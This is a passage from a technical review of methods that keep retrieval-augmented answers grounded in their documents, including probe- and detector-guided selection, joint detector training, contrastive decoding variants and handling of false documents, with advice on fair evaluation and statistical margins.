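| 1 | 0 | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 30.7% | 21.8% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32.3% | 21.9% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 34.5% | 21.8% |

Selection by the probes kept improving, while selection by Gemma's grades stopped improving early. Both methods used the same vote, so the difference comes from the scores. This is good evidence that a probe does not necessarily stop being useful quickly when it is used to select from an unchanged model.

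But even with 256 candidates, the bound is lower than for four successive best-of-eight choices. The experiment doesn't show what happens over a long chain of choices in which each selected chunk becomes context for the next.

Gemini is also not a fully independent grader, because it labelled the probes' training data. If it consistently accepted a certain kind of bad correction, the probes could learn to reward that mistake, and Gemini would then grade the result as a success. The team manually checked more than 500 examples, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

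#### Whether the probes still worked after training

Prasad and colleagues selected responses by running the reward probes on either the trained model's hidden states or the original model's. With 32 candidates, the selected responses resolved 55.3% of detected errors using the trained model's hidden states and 55.5% using the original's. Training had therefore not noticeably damaged the probes' ranking, so the system didn't need to keep a second copy of the model in memory.

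Selection helped much less after training, though. Choosing among 32 responses instead of taking a single one raised the original model's success rate from 17.1% to 30.7%, but raised the trained model's only from 52.2% to 55.3%. Training may already have captured most of the benefit the probes could provide, or the model's responses may have become more alike.

The reward did not use the probes that find errors. These probes caught about 62% of wrong claims in the original model's text and 61% in the trained model's. When the system inserted corrections into the trained model's answers, the probes' recall fell to 56%, and 85% of the claims they flagged were wrong.

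#### Side effects of the reward

Training also made the model less likely to maintain correct claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. The original model maintained them about 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, probably because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim, even a correct one. The system raised about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for the correct claims it changed as a result.

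The easiest reward to earn also had a strong effect early in training. After 60 of the 360 steps, the model correctly retracted about half of the detected errors but fixed fewer than 3% of them, down from 4% before training. The team had expected retractions to be easier to learn, so they capped the retraction reward and adjusted it to encourage more corrections. By the end of training, the model fixed about 16% of detected errors in a single attempt.

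The quality of the score also mattered. In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's written judgements as the reward, and the trained model made more factual errors than before. The team blamed Gemma's poor ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

About 3% of answers with inserted corrections went badly wrong. In one, the model was describing a real US court case when it falsely said it had never heard of the case. It then repeatedly resumed and retracted the description. Average claim counts can hide failures like this, so a builder should also read a sample of complete answers.

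### Training the detector and the generator together

Training on a detector's score rewards the model for getting high scores. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, instead train the model to make its hidden states easier for a detector to classify correctly. They add a small neural network, the detection head, at a middle layer and train it together with low-rank adapters in the language model:

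total loss = next-token loss + λ × detection loss

The detection loss is high when the head gives a supported token a high probability of being unsupported, or an unsupported token a low one, so this training does not directly reward the model for fooling the detector. λ is set to 1, which gives the two losses equal weight.

Ridder and colleagues built their training and test data from Wikipedia facts with sources dated after 23 May 2024, so the four models that wrote the answers could not have learned them. They made 2,315 prompts whose documents contained the answer and 2,308 whose documents were similar but lacked it. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens in the answers. When one person checked 100 answers, its labels had an F1 score of 95.4%.

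For Llama 2 7B, joint training raised the AUROC for separating supported from unsupported tokens at the middle layer from 0.789 to 0.896. Training on reference answers without the detection loss didn't improve the AUROC. The table shows how the models' own answers changed.

| Model and training | Answers with unsupported content | Same, when documents contain the answer | Same, when they don't | Prompts declined |
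|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 57.0% | 43.0% | 70.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, reference answers only | 43.8% | 60.9% | 26.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, joint training | 13.3% | 15.5% | 11.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 5.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, joint training | 3.6% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 46.8% |

Ideally a model would decline half of these prompts. Much of Llama 2's improvement came from learning to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but its answers also improved when the documents contained it. Training on reference answers alone made the model decline too often. The more recent Qwen3 4B started with far fewer errors, so joint training lowered its error rate by only two percentage points.

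The detector transferred unevenly to other data. With Qwen3 4B, its token-level AUROC was 0.933 on the team's own test set, 0.903 on answers to questions from RAGTruth, and 0.770 on HDM-Bench, another set of answers with marked errors. Ridder and colleagues didn't check whether performance fell on unrelated benchmarks.

These results show that a detector and a generator can improve together, but they don't test detector-guided decoding. The four original models wrote the answers in the team's test set, so the detector's AUROC on that set doesn't measure how well it catches the errors that remain after joint training. Anyone who wants to use this detector for best-of-k would first need to test it on the jointly trained model's answers, before and after selection.

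### Checks for a system in use

A second detector can help reveal over-optimisation if it scores the output but is never used to choose it or to tune the system. It should use different information from the selecting detector, and training the two on different labels makes shared mistakes less likely. If selection uses attention patterns, for example, the second detector could be the observer probe built by Rathmayr and colleagues, which reads another model's hidden states. Once the observer has processed the text, calculating the score takes less than half a millisecond. If the selecting detector's average score keeps rising as k increases while the second detector's score levels off or falls, over-optimisation is a likely cause.

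Two detectors can still miss the same errors, so people should compare a sample of the answers with the retrieved documents, without knowing which setting produced each answer. An automatic judge can cover more answers, but it should be a different model from the one that labelled the detector's training data. Both kinds of judge should count supported claims as well as unsupported ones.

The builder can measure accuracy again on the selected text by reusing the labelled continuations from the within-prompt AUROC test. If there are 32 for each point, the builder can draw random subsets of size k = 2, 4, 8 and 16 and count how often the detector's top-scoring continuation is grounded for each k, without generating or labelling anything new. Khalaf and colleagues' method can use the same labels to find the best k.

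For each k, the builder should compare the winners' average predicted probability of being grounded with the share that actually are. If the winners average 0.92 but only 80% are grounded, the detector overestimates by 12 percentage points. A gap that widens as k rises is a direct sign of the winner's curse. AUROC measured only on the winners is harder to interpret. Their scores are all high and close together, so AUROC can fall even when the detector's probabilities are still accurate.

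Testing single choices can't reveal problems that build up over an answer, so the builder also needs to generate complete answers at several values of k and compare the detector's errors near the beginning with those near the end. If the gap between predicted and actual groundedness grows in later chunks, and grows faster at higher k, repeated selection may be leading the model into text the detector judges less accurately.

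If accuracy falls, the builder can lower k, use soft best-of-n or retrain the detector with labelled winners added to its data. After retraining, the system will select different text and may expose new mistakes, so the builder should repeat the checks with new prompts.

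## Testing whether the method beats simpler ways to keep answers grounded

A detector can stay accurate when used for selection and still add little, because a stricter prompt or a small model that reads the text may prevent just as many errors. To find out, a buyer or reviewer needs results for the guided system and the simpler alternatives on the same questions.

### Designing the comparison

Every version of the system should get the same questions, retrieved documents and prompt. The testers should put equal effort into tuning each version, using questions kept out of the test. Four comparisons help isolate what the detector contributes.

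| Compare the guided system with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The benefit of the whole system |
| A random pick from the same k samples | The detector's effect, apart from the effect of sampling |
| The most likely of the same k samples | What the detector adds to the model's own probabilities |
| An entailment checker in the same loop | What internal signals add to reading the text |

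With chunk selection, the versions can share identical samples only in the first round, because each version then continues from the chunk it selected. In later rounds, they should draw the same number of samples with the same settings.

An internal detector that only ties with the entailment checker may still be useful, since the two may catch different errors. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their probe's score with that of a trained text detector, and the average ranked answers better than the text detector alone. A combination of the internal detector and the entailment checker is therefore worth testing too.

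The results should include the share of claims that are grounded, the number of claims per answer and the number of empty answers. The judge should be independent of the detector's training labels and shouldn't be told which version produced each answer, as when checking a system in use.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) is a good model for such a test, although it compares methods that don't use a detector. The researchers drew 1,000 examples for each task, used 200 of them to choose every method's settings by the same rule, and tested on the rest. At each step, all methods used the same random numbers for sampling, so any difference in output came from how each method scored the tokens. The researchers repeated the test with three random seeds.

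### What the 2024 studies compared

The table applies these checks to the two founding studies of steering with documents.

| Check | Lookback selection | FOD |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Yes | Yes |
| Random pick from the same samples | No | No |
| Most likely sample | No | For whole answers only |
| Entailment checker | Yes, in the same loop | For whole answers only |
| Context-aware decoding | No | Yes |
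| Judge independent of the training labels | Not for summaries | Yes |
| Number of claims | No | Yes |
| Repeated decoding runs | No | None reported |

Wu and colleagues reranked whole answers by likelihood, and their results show how much a system can gain without a detector. The next table averages those results for Llama 2 7B on question answering, news summaries and business descriptions. It omits biographies because the published comparison appears to combine groundedness from one set of biographies with claim counts from another.

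| Method | Share grounded | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.595 | 11.2 |
| Most likely of six answers | 0.628 | 10.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.644 | 11.3 |
| Best of six by AlignScore | 0.646 | 10.5 |
| Best of six by SynCheck | 0.659 | 10.8 |
| Full FOD | 0.689 | 8.1 |

Choosing the most likely answer achieved about half the gain of choosing by SynCheck. Context-aware decoding achieved more than three-quarters of that gain without reducing the number of claims. FOD had the highest share of grounded claims but made about a quarter fewer claims than greedy decoding.

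By the same rough multiplication as before, FOD cut ungrounded claims on these tasks from about 4.7 to 2.7 per answer, but it also cut grounded claims from 6.5 to 5.4. Context-aware decoding cut ungrounded claims only to 4.3 but raised grounded ones to 7.0. FOD is the better choice if an ungrounded claim does much more harm than a missing grounded one.

### When one model labels the training data and judges the result

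Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the ungrounded phrases in their detector's training data, then used GPT-4o with the same prompt to judge the XSum summaries. The detector could therefore have learned GPT-4o's mistakes and gained credit for them. Gemini posed the same risk in the study by Prasad and colleagues.

This bias can't explain the whole result. The stronger entailment checker was trained on other labels, yet it raised the share of correct summaries by as much as the lookback detector did. The hidden-state probes brought no improvement, even though they were trained on GPT-4o's labels. On Natural Questions, the team scored answers by matching them against reference answers, so GPT-4o's judgments couldn't affect the score. Using GPT-4o both to label training data and to judge summaries could still have inflated the lookback detector's gain on summaries.

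The team also had people check GPT-4o's verdicts on 70 summaries. The first reviewers, who were authors and colleagues, agreed with 68. Two further raters then checked each summary, and a majority rejected GPT-4o's verdict in only two cases. A majority also agreed with 47 of GPT-4o's 50 verdicts on answers to Natural Questions.

The check is weaker than these figures make it seem. The raters saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. And with two errors in 70, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. If all those errors favoured the guided summaries, they could account for the whole 9.6-point gain. That is unlikely, but a better check would rule it out by having raters judge guided and greedy summaries separately, without seeing GPT-4o's verdict or knowing which system wrote each one.

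A second automatic judge is also affordable. Chuang and colleagues paid about $8 for GPT-4o to judge 1,000 XSum summaries. If the gains are similar under two judges from different developers, they are less likely to come from a quirk of one judge.

### How large a difference has to be

When two methods each answer n questions and get shares p₁ and p₂ right, a rough 95% margin for the difference is

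margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Lookback selection gains 9.6 ± 4.4 percentage points on XSum (1,000 articles) and 3.0 ± 2.4 points on Natural Questions (2,655 questions). Both gains are probably real, but the one on Natural Questions could be less than one point. When the team moved the detector to the 13-billion-parameter model, the gain on XSum was 3.2 ± 4.4 points, which could be due to chance.

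The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. In fact both methods answered the same questions, and a paired calculation can use this. Let b be the number of questions that only the guided system gets right, and c the number that only greedy decoding gets right:

paired margin = 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If guidance fixes 196 of 1,000 summaries and breaks 100, the net gain is 9.6 points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If it fixes 296 and breaks 200, the gain is the same but the margin grows to 4.3 points. Chuang and colleagues did not publish the numbers of summaries fixed and broken. Anyone running a new test should, because these numbers also show how many good answers the system damages.

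FOD's test sets were smaller, with 150 prompts each for questions, summaries and business descriptions. If the grounded share has a standard deviation of 0.3 across answers, the margin of error for an unpaired comparison with 150 prompts is about 0.07. FOD's gain of 0.14 on Llama's answers to questions exceeds this margin, but its gain of 0.054 on summaries doesn't.

These margins don't account for mistakes by the judge or for how much the result would change if the team retrained the detector on new examples.

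### A strict prompt as the baseline

The simplest alternative is to instruct the model to answer only from the documents. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave GPT-4o-mini this instruction for 250 biomedical questions. They also told it to cite a source for each claim and to say when the sources held too little evidence. The answers' faithfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 across five retrieval methods.

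Bal and Puhan suggest that the prompt kept faithfulness high even when retrieval was worse. That is plausible, but they didn't test a looser prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the prompt's effect. GPT-4o-mini also judged its own answers.

The faithfulness score has a more basic problem. It rose to 0.978 when the model received no documents at all. Bal and Puhan explain that the metric checks for claims that contradict the documents, and without documents there can be no contradictions. In the library example, such a metric would not flag the invented £2 million because the passage doesn't mention the cost.

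A separate score for how well the answer addressed the question revealed the failure, falling from 0.658–0.701 with documents to 0.287 without them. Testers can therefore check a groundedness metric by running it on answers written without documents, giving the judge the documents only after the answers are written. A sound metric should give many of those answers low scores.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a strict prompt. The study tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on ordinary passages, which stated the true answer, and counterfactual passages, which stated a different answer that the model was supposed to follow. The strict prompt raised the score by 2.2 points on counterfactual passages and made no difference on ordinary ones. It increased the number of tokens processed by only 3%.

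A strict prompt adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't reliably stop a model from answering from memory. A fair test should use the same strict prompt in every version, including the one guided by the detector. Otherwise the detector may get credit for preventing errors that one sentence in the prompt would have prevented.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding amplifies the difference that the documents make to each prediction. If p(v) is the probability of token v with the documents and p₀(v) is its probability without them, the method scores each token as

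score(v) = (1 + β) × log p(v) − β × log p₀(v)

and converts the scores back into probabilities. With β = 0 the model is unchanged, and larger values give the documents more influence.

Suppose the model has learned a wrong reopening year for the library. With the passage, it gives the wrong "2018" a probability of 0.5 and the correct "2021" 0.4. Without the passage, it gives "2018" 0.8 and "2021" 0.05. With β = 1, the new weights are 0.5²/0.8 = 0.31 for "2018" and 0.4²/0.05 = 3.2 for "2021", which makes "2021" about ten times as likely as "2018".

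The same formula can damage a correct answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France, and the passage names Paris as the capital but also mentions Lyon. The passage raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.95 and that of "Lyon" from 0.0001 to 0.01. With β = 1, both weights come to about 1.0, so the model is about as likely to write "Lyon" as "Paris". This happens because the formula favors tokens whose probability rises by a large factor, and the probability of a well-known answer is already too high to rise much.

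Lee and colleagues found that context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on counterfactual passages but lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it got wrong 7.1% of the questions that plain sampling had answered correctly. Doubling the chosen strength increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

Results on longer answers were also uneven. In Wu and colleagues' tests with Mistral, context-aware decoding slightly beat FOD on summaries, with a grounded share of 0.799 against 0.796, and made more claims. But on business descriptions it scored 0.378, below greedy decoding's 0.431. On Llama's biographies from the FActScore test, it lowered the grounded share from 0.489 to 0.278. FOD clearly beat context-aware decoding on most of the other tasks, so a single average would hide the cases where the simpler method is enough.

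Factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), the method that Lee and colleagues propose in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tries to keep the gain without the damage. It compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One swaps the passage for an unrelated one, and the other tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Let ℓ(v) be the log-probability of a token with the full prompt, ℓ_E(v) its value with the unrelated passage, and ℓ_D(v) its value with the opposite instruction:

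score(v) = ℓ(v) + γ_D × [ℓ(v) − ℓ_D(v)] + γ_E × [ℓ(v) − ℓ_E(v)]

The instruction had much less effect on ordinary passages than on counterfactual ones. FCD can therefore amplify that effect strongly with little risk to ordinary answers, and the team set γ_D to 1.0 and γ_E to 0.5.

### Checking for the answer in the passage

Accept-or-Repair (AoR), the system tested in *Accept or Repair*, uses an even simpler check. The model first answers normally. The program keeps a short answer if its exact words appear in the passage, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Otherwise, the program tries context-aware decoding, then a variant that contrasts the prompt with an instruction to ignore the passage, and returns the first replacement that passes the check. It also rejects a replacement that repeats the model's answer from memory when the passage favours another answer.

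*Two Views, Two Strengths* and *Accept or Repair* share a first author, test questions and baseline runs, so their results are directly comparable, but their figures for context-aware decoding come from the same measurement. The table gives the change in score from plain sampling. The token count for FCD is an estimate based on its use of three full-length prompts.

| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
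|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | +2.2 | 0.0 | 1.03× |
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18× |
| Both together | +9.6 | −3.6 | 1.21× |
| FCD | +7.2 | +0.8 | About 3× |
| AoR | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71× |

AoR avoided almost all the damage to ordinary answers because it left most of them alone. It turned four of the 24,639 initially correct answers to ordinary passages wrong. The word match was also better at choosing which answers to repair than an entailment model, the model's own confidence or asking the model to check itself. Those alternatives often accepted answers from memory that differed from the passage.

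Lee and colleagues also replaced the contrastive repairs with new samples from an ordinary or strict prompt. This lowered AoR's average score by 3.0 to 3.9 points, but the version with the strict prompt still beat every baseline. When answers are short phrases from the documents, checking that the answer's words appear there and asking again if they don't is therefore a strong alternative to a detector. Any detector for such a system should have to beat this method.

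The check has limits on other tasks. If a user asks when the library reopened, it would accept "2019" because that year appears in the passage, even though it is when the library closed. It would also reject a good paraphrase. For one-sentence answers, the team required every content word that wasn't in the question to appear in the passage, which would reject many acceptable summaries.

### Grounded Decoding

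In June 2026, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, proposed a different comparison. Their method also runs the model twice, but the second run sees the documents without the question. The program then combines the two distributions:

log q(v) = (1 − η) × log p_full(v) + η × log p_docs(v) − A

Here p_full is the usual distribution, p_docs comes from the run without the question, and A makes the probabilities sum to one. With η = 0, the output matches ordinary RAG. A token needs a reasonable probability in both runs to get a high combined probability.

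In the library example, suppose the full run again gives "2018" 0.5 and "2021" 0.4, while the run without the question gives them 0.01 and 0.6. With η = 0.6, "2021" becomes about eleven times as likely as "2018".

The program sets η separately for each token. It raises η when the two runs disagree and lowers it when the retriever's scores suggest the documents are poor. In one biography, η was 0.06 for the word "The" and 0.66 for the birth year "1947". The method therefore acts mostly on names, dates and other details, and it does so without using a trained detector.

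Shihab and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tuned all the methods on separate questions with the same tuning budget. They always prompted the model to use only the provided documents, so the gains are in addition to any from that strict instruction. All values in the table are percentages, except for the time. "Support" is the share of answers to Natural Questions that the evidence supports.

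| Method | FActScore | Support | Exact match, Natural Questions | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71.2 | 62.1 | 41.2 | 12.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 74.5 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 24.1 |
| Grounded Decoding | 84.5 | 74.8 | 47.6 | 25.0 |

The 95% margins on these scores are between 0.8 and 1.5 points, so chance doesn't explain the gains. Shorter answers don't explain them either, because the number of facts per biography fell only from 24.5 to 23.4. Supported facts rose from about 17.4 to 19.8, while unsupported ones fell from 7.1 to 3.6.

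The run without the question mattered most. When the team replaced it with a run given the question but no documents, FActScore dropped to 76.5. With the weight fixed across the answer, the score was still 81.2.

But without the question, the second run has nothing to show which part of the documents matters. Shihab and colleagues warn that this run becomes ambiguous when the documents describe several people or places, or when the answer combines several passages. They didn't compare their method with FOD, lookback selection or any other detector. Such a comparison would be especially useful because Grounded Decoding takes about as long as context-aware decoding and needs no labelled data.

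*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes another method that uses no detector. It adds a bonus to the scores of tokens that the source supports. Its most selective version, which estimates the relevance of each token, was not consistently better when the source strongly conflicted with what the model had learned.

### When the documents are wrong

All these methods, including steering with a groundedness detector, make the model follow its documents more closely, so they can make answers worse when the documents are false. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that Grounded Decoding may reproduce incorrect retrieved text.

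*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) shows how strongly false documents can affect a model. The NQ-Swap dataset pairs questions with real passages in which the true answer has been replaced with a false one. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions correctly without the passages but only 42.0% with them, even with a warning in the prompt that the text might be misleading.

Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD) uses the user's instruction to decide which source to trust. It draws on three distributions: one from the ordinary prompt, one from a prompt that tells the model to follow the most relevant snippet, and one from prompts without documents. IGD first compares short answers from the last two. It returns the answer from memory if that answer is stable across three prompts, the model without documents assigns it at least three times the probability of the snippet's answer, and the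 ordinary prompt does not favour the snippet's answer.

In all other cases, the program adjusts each token:

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × [p_context(v) / p_memory(v)]^λ

A positive λ favours the documents and a negative one favours memory. The program keeps λ near zero when the two sources agree. When they disagree, the sign of λ depends on the user's instruction and on which source gives the more confident prediction.

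Suppose the library reopened in 2021 and the model has learned this, but the passage misprints the year as "2012". The ordinary prompt gives "2012" a probability of 0.6 and "2021" 0.3. The snippet gives them 0.9 and 0.05, and memory gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With λ = −0.5, the weights become 0.6/√9 = 0.2 for "2012" and 1.12 for "2021", so the correct year ranks higher.

The table shows the percentage of true answers from Qwen3-32B when the prompt asked it to be sceptical of the documents.

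| Test set | Documents | No documents | Ordinary RAG | IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Correct | 35.4 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| TriviaQA | Correct | 62.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| SQuAD | Correct | 32.4 | 90.4 | 89.8 |
| ConflictBank | False | 56.4 | 15.0 | 50.2 |
| NQ-Swap | False | 70.0 | 27.0 | 71.5 |
| CounterFact | False | 84.6 | 10.0 | 75.4 |

Across the five models tested, IGD gained 13 to 65 points on each set with false documents and lost 0.6 to 7.2 points on each set with correct ones. In a breakdown of the answers given with false documents, the share that repeated the false claim fell from 57.9% to 22.5%.

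Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong. When the results for Qwen3-32B are averaged, IGD gives more true answers if at least 5% of questions come with false documents of this kind. The threshold is about 14% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that lost more on correct documents.

The break-even point also assumes that the model has learned the correct answer. Companies often use RAG for private records or recent events, where the model's memory is empty or out of date. If a policy changed last month, a model that relied on its memory would give the old one. The test should therefore include correct but surprising documents, such as the new policy.

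When the prompt told the models to follow the documents strictly, IGD made them do so more often. On NQ-Swap, Qwen3-32B gave the passage's answer 72.5% of the time, up from 63.0%. Jin and colleagues did not compare IGD with context-aware decoding or with a groundedness detector.

NQ-Swap also shows why testers must define success. In *Accept or Repair*, a model scored points for repeating the false answer in the passage, because the test measured whether it followed the text. In the sceptical version of Jin and colleagues' test, giving that answer counted as an error. Reporting both groundedness and truth avoids this confusion.

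### Tests on larger and newer models

The evidence for steering with internal detectors comes mainly from small, old models. Chuang and colleagues steered models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues ran FOD only on 7-billion-parameter models. Competing methods have been tested on somewhat larger models. FCD also beat the other methods on Qwen3-32B, and Lee and colleagues tested AoR on models including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. None of these studies steered a leading closed model. Rehman and Yeh used GPT-6 Luna, but filtered its claims after it finished writing.

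Newer models make fewer errors, so a test needs more questions to show a benefit. If a method halves the share of flawed answers from 5% to 2.5%, an unpaired test needs about 900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level. If the share falls from 1% to 0.5%, the test needs about 4,700. In the RAGognizer study, Qwen3 4B gave unsupported content in only 5.6% of answers before any extra training.

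The judge also has to be more accurate. If 1% of answers are flawed and the judge wrongly flags 3% of good ones, about three-quarters of its flags will be false alarms. People would need to check the flagged answers from every version and a sample of those the judge passed.

Limited access to closed models restricts which methods a buyer can test. Context-aware decoding, Grounded Decoding and Context-Fidelity Boosting need the model's token scores, which online services often don't provide in full, and internal detectors need even more access. A buyer can still compare a strict prompt, the word check with a second attempt, and several sampled answers ranked by an entailment checker or by a probe on an open observer model.
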